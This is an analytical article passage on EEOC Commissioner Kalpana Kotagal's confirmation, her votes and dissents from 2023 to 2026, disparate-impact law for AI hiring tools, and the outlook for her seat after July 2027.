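The EEOC's announcement of Kotagal's swearing-in wrongly dates her confirmation to July 14. The Senate Press Gallery's *Thursday, July 13, 2023* (2023) and Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, July 13, 2023* (2023) both record the vote on July 13. The mistake may come from the date of her formal appointment, since the EEOC's *Kalpana Kotagal, Commissioner* gives July 14 as the date Biden designated her a member.

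Some supporters also exaggerated the delay. The National Women's Law Center, in *Kalpana Kotagal's Long-Awaited Confirmation Today as EEOC Commissioner Is Good News for Workers*, put it at 18 months and blamed it for leaving the Commission "deadlocked." Kotagal had waited a little over 15 months from her nomination, and for roughly the first half of that time the Commission had a Republican majority, so it was not deadlocked. The delay shortened her time in office, because her five-year term had started in July 2022, more than 13 months before Burrows swore her in on August 9, 2023.

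## Her record on the Commission since 2023

Kotagal's arrival in August 2023 gave Democrats their 3–2 majority. Shortly before, Burrows had given a speech on her priorities, which included bias in artificial intelligence, equal pay, harassment and protections for pregnant workers, according to OnLabor's *techwork august 10 2023* (2023). The Commission acted on harassment and protections for pregnant workers in April 2024, in two 3–2 votes along party lines. Kotagal voted with the majority, and neither measure would have passed without her vote.

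One was a rule under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which Senator Casey was sponsoring at the time of her hearing and Congress passed in December 2022. The Act covers pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions. Congress told the EEOC to write the details, so the rule binds employers, unlike the agency's guidance. The parties disagreed about what counts as a related condition. The majority included abortion, so a worker could ask for time off to have one. Andrea Lucas, then one of the two Republican commissioners, has said the rule improperly extended protection to workers seeking abortions, birth control or fertility treatment, according to WGAU's *Trump nominates Justice Department official to an EEOC seat* (2026). A court later ordered the Commission to revise the abortion provision.

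The other measure was guidance on harassment. Michigan Public's *Trump's EEOC strikes harassment guidance amid debate over transgender protections* (2026) reported that it was nearly 200 pages long, with more than 70 examples, and that the agency had considered about 38,000 public comments. Most of it restated settled law. In the new and disputed part, the agency said harassment could include repeatedly and deliberately using the wrong name or pronoun for a transgender worker, or denying that worker a bathroom matching their gender identity. Lucas dissented, arguing that *Bostock* covers only hiring and firing. She had a point about bathrooms, which the Supreme Court had expressly left undecided. But Title VII also covers working conditions, and courts have long treated severe harassment as a change in those conditions, so it is hard to see why transgender workers would have no protection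 from it.

From January 2024, Kotagal also led REACH, an EEOC outreach program for vulnerable workers and underserved communities, according to her EEOC biography. The program addressed a problem she had raised in her testimony on arbitration, that many workers with a complaint never file one.

### The firings and the lost quorum

In late January 2025, President Trump fired Burrows and Jocelyn Samuels, two of the Commission's three Democrats. No president had ever removed an EEOC commissioner before the end of a term. One seat was already vacant, so only Kotagal and Lucas remained, with Lucas as acting chair. The Commission needs three members for a quorum, so for more than eight months it could not hold formal votes to adopt or repeal policies.

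This protected the harassment guidance, which Lucas had promised to rescind. But as chair, Lucas could still do a good deal without a vote. She set the agency's priorities, and that March she issued the documents on diversity programs.

The Senate restored the quorum in October 2025 by confirming Brittany Panuccio, a Republican. The next month, HR Dive reported, Kotagal told an American Bar Association conference that the majority could now go ahead with its plans. She expected it to drop the harassment guidance "fairly quickly" and to revise the pregnancy rule. She still saw room for bipartisan work on pregnancy accommodation, but said she would "fiercely oppose" other efforts.

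### Dissents in 2026

At its first meeting, on January 14, 2026, the new majority changed how the Commission schedules votes. Under a January 2025 procedure, any commissioner could request a public or private meeting on an item before the vote. The Commission could not vote until the meeting had taken place or the commissioner had withdrawn the request. Because the chair decided when to hold the meeting, a single commissioner could force a discussion but not block a decision.

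Lucas and Panuccio voted to rescind the procedure, and Kotagal voted against. In Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Gives Chair Power to Deny Policy Shift Meeting Requests* (2026), Lucas said she would grant meeting requests "wherever possible" but had many items to get through and meant to be efficient. Panuccio was confident that the chair would not act "secretly or silently." Kotagal replied that commissioners would have no way to hold Lucas to her promise. She said most chairs had honored such requests, but Janet Dhillon had sometimes refused during Trump's first term. Kotagal moved to postpone the vote for three months, and then to suspend the procedure for three months instead of ending it, but both motions failed.

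The repeal was a smaller break with tradition than it sounds, because Democrats had adopted the procedure only when they were about to lose power. Burr had complained in 2022 that Burrows held no public meetings, so both parties seem to value such meetings more when in the minority. Still, Kotagal was right that a promise from the chair is a weaker safeguard than a written rule, and her compromise would have required the majority to give up very little.

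On January 22 the Commission rescinded the harassment guidance, again by 2–1. A federal judge in Texas had struck down its sections on gender identity the previous May, and the agency had already greyed them out on its website. Kotagal accepted that the majority could remove the parts it disliked, but objected that it was "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" by scrapping the rest, including material on online harassment, without asking the public. She moved to postpone the vote until the agency had taken comments or held a meeting for public input. Neither Republican supported her, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026).

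Lucas argued that the Commission can make only procedural rules and has no power to issue policy statements interpreting Title VII. Kotagal countered that, by the logic of the Texas ruling, the guidance was a substantive rule, meaning one that changes people's legal duties, and that an agency must invite comments before it repeals such a rule. HR Dive noted that the EEOC had said the same in a court filing. This is her best argument from that day. If the guidance was a substantive rule, the majority skipped a required step. If it only interpreted the law, the majority didn't need to ask for comments, but then it is less clear why the Commission lacked the power to issue it.

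Withdrawing the guidance did not make harassment any less illegal, and both Republicans said the agency would keep bringing cases. But small employers without lawyers had relied on the document to learn what the law requires. Craig Leen, a lawyer who served in the Labor Department in Trump's first term, told Michigan Public that guidance is of little help once the agency no longer believes it. He also estimated that 95 percent of the content was uncontroversial and hoped the EEOC would reissue it, which is close to what Kotagal had wanted.

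Before the public meeting that day, the commissioners voted privately on two other items, and both passed along party lines. One concerned the Commission's authority to start or join lawsuits, a subject Senator Braun had pressed Kotagal about in 2022.

In July 2026 she voted against the agency's regulatory agenda, its list of planned rule changes. The largest change was to stop collecting workforce data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to report each year how many men and women of each race work in each of ten job categories. The reports typically cover more than 50 million employees at 73,000 employers. Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the Commission voted 2–1 on July 21 to propose ending the reports, subject to 30 days of public comment.

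Lucas argued that the reports cost employers "hundreds of millions of dollars" even when nobody has accused them of anything, and may encourage them to discriminate to improve their numbers. A cost of $300 million a year would average about $4,100 per employer. Kotagal said the agency uses the data to tell whether a single worker's charge is part of a wider pattern. Her example was Vallarta, a California supermarket chain that the EEOC was investigating for allegedly refusing to recruit, hire or promote non-Hispanic people. Its report showed a nearly 100 percent Hispanic workforce. The example was well chosen because Lucas had made this kind of discrimination a priority.

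If the reports ended, the agency could still demand a company's records after receiving a charge, but it would lose the figures for other employers, which investigators need to tell whether a workforce is unusual for its industry and region. Kotagal also cited a 2024 EEOC report, based on years of such data, which found that women had made almost no gains in the tech sector between 2014 and 2022. The agency has since taken that report off its website. Lucas's worry that companies use the numbers to hire by race is plausible for some, but a group of former Democratic commissioners and agency lawyers said there was little evidence that this is routine.

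Kotagal's position on another major repeal is less clear. On June 29, 2026, the Commission rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed some voluntary programs, such as training for women and minorities. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, explains that companies can no longer defend against a discrimination claim by showing they relied on the guidelines in good faith, so the repeal matters more than the loss of ordinary guidance. News coverage did not report how Kotagal voted. It would be surprising if she had supported the repeal, because the ACLU had relied on the guidelines to defend her inclusion rider. A week later, she said the changes on the new agenda would "weaken civil rights protections for workers" (Olson and Savage, *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit*, 2026),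 but that agenda concerned later proposals.

### Disparate impact and hiring software

Legal claims against AI hiring tools depend heavily on disparate impact. Employers rarely tell a program to reject women or Black applicants, but a program that learns from past hiring decisions can reproduce the patterns in them. OnLabor gives the example of a zip code whose applicants have received low scores over the years. If most of them are Black, the software may screen out Black applicants without any data on race. Perhaps nobody intended this, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that anyone did.

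Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women to a recruiter. The women's selection rate is 70 percent of the men's. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact. The gap is about 4.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The employer would then have to show that what the software measures is relevant to the job.

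These cases are easier in one respect than the one against Wal-Mart, because a program that scores every applicant the same way probably counts as a single practice. But applicants have a harder time finding out how the program scored everyone else.

The EEOC's best-known step on AI during Kotagal's tenure was the brief it filed in *Mobley v. Workday* in April 2024. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and been turned down for all of them. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that the discrimination laws did not cover it. The EEOC argued that if Mobley's account was true, the law could cover Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the companies. It took no position on whether the software discriminated. That July the judge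 rejected the employment agency theory but let the case proceed on the agent theory. Because many employers may use the same tool, a worker who can sue the vendor does not have to sue each employer separately.

In January 2025 the EEOC took down its AI guidance, including a May 2023 document on how to check hiring software for adverse impact. In April Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, concluded that the order makes it difficult for the EEOC to act against technology that discriminates unintentionally. In September the agency moved to close its remaining disparate-impact charges.

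The National Law Review pointed out that Title VII still applies to AI tools as it does to any other selection method. Workers whose charges the EEOC closes can also still sue, but without the help of the agency's investigators, who can demand a company's data before anyone files a lawsuit. Without that data, an applicant rejected by a program may not have enough evidence to interest a lawyer.

Kotagal had little formal part in these decisions. The 2023 document came out before she joined the Commission, and the agency closed the charges when it had no quorum. Her own views on AI hiring tools are hard to establish because she does not appear to have discussed them in public, and it is unclear how she voted on the Workday brief. Burrows and Keith Sonderling, a Republican commissioner until 2024, often spoke about the subject, but their speeches are not evidence of her views.

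At the conference in November 2025, Kotagal said that, given Trump's order, the Commission's documents on disparate impact "may all be vulnerable." According to HR Dive, she was referring to the guidance on national origin and on criminal records, and possibly the agency's compliance manual.

Kotagal dissented on October 28, 2026, when the Commission voted 2–1 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance had cautioned employers about rejecting applicants for having a record, because arrest and conviction rates differ by race and a blanket ban can therefore have a disparate impact. Lucas said the repeal kept the agency within the limits Congress had set. The EEOC said in its announcement that employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance.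 The July agenda also included a plan to rescind the 1980 guidelines on national origin, which warn employers against requiring workers to speak only English.

The EEOC may repeal the Uniform Guidelines next. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion calling them unlawful and unconstitutional because, in its view, they encourage employers to make decisions based on race. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its own regulations. The EEOC has sent a proposed repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027.

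The Justice Department's concern has some basis, because an employer who sees a ratio of 70 percent might pass more women until the ratio reaches 80 percent, which would be intentional discrimination. But the employer could also test whether the software predicts good work and stop using it if it doesn't, and the guidelines explain how to run such a test. For AI tools, losing the guidelines would probably matter more than losing the 2023 document, which mostly explained how to apply them. They also appear to be the guidelines that Sterling promised to follow when it settled with Kotagal's clients.

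### Her seat after July 2027

Kotagal's term ends on July 1, 2027, but Title VII allows her to stay on temporarily if she has no successor, as Dhillon did. If the president has not nominated anyone for the seat, she can stay for no more than 60 days while Congress is in session, so she would have to leave around the end of August at the earliest. If he has, she can stay until the Senate ends its session for the year, usually in December or early January.

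Trump could also fire her sooner. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of independent agencies from being fired at will. The 6–3 decision upheld Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Samuels had sued over her own dismissal, arguing that Congress gave EEOC commissioners staggered terms to insulate them from political pressure. She dropped the case a week after the ruling because she saw no "viable path forward." Kotagal would have a weaker claim than Slaughter did because Title VII does not list grounds for removing a commissioner.

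For now, Kotagal's best protection is the quorum requirement. The Commission has three members and needs all three to hold formal votes, so if Trump fired her, Lucas and Panuccio would lose the ability to use their Republican majority in those votes.

In November 2026, Trump nominated Matthew Zandi, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, for Samuels's old seat. If the Senate confirmed him, the Commission would have four members, and its three Republicans would make a quorum even if Kotagal left. They would lose that quorum if one of them left too. Because the law allows at most three members from one party, Trump could not give Kotagal's seat to a fourth Republican.

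The Senate HELP Committee questioned Zandi on December 2. Patty Murray, who had chaired Kotagal's hearing, asked whether the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act covers fertility treatment, breastfeeding at work and recovery from an abortion. According to *EEOC Nominee Refuses to Say if Women Can be Fired for IUDs* (Hagerty, 2026), a press release from Murray's office, Zandi declined to answer because the Justice Department was handling litigation on those issues. His answers give little indication of how he would vote, but Republicans could prevail even if he did not join Lucas on every question.

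His supporters have little time to get him confirmed, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and leading Democrats have vowed not to confirm any of Trump's EEOC nominees, in protest at the firings. If the Senate does not act before January, his nomination will go back to the president, as Kotagal's did in 2023.

In that case her departure would leave two commissioners and no quorum. Trump would have a reason to keep her in office for as long as possible, which he could do by nominating someone for her seat, even someone the Senate would never confirm. Once she left, the Commission could not complete its remaining repeals or reverse the earlier ones. Lucas would still run the agency, as she did for most of 2025.
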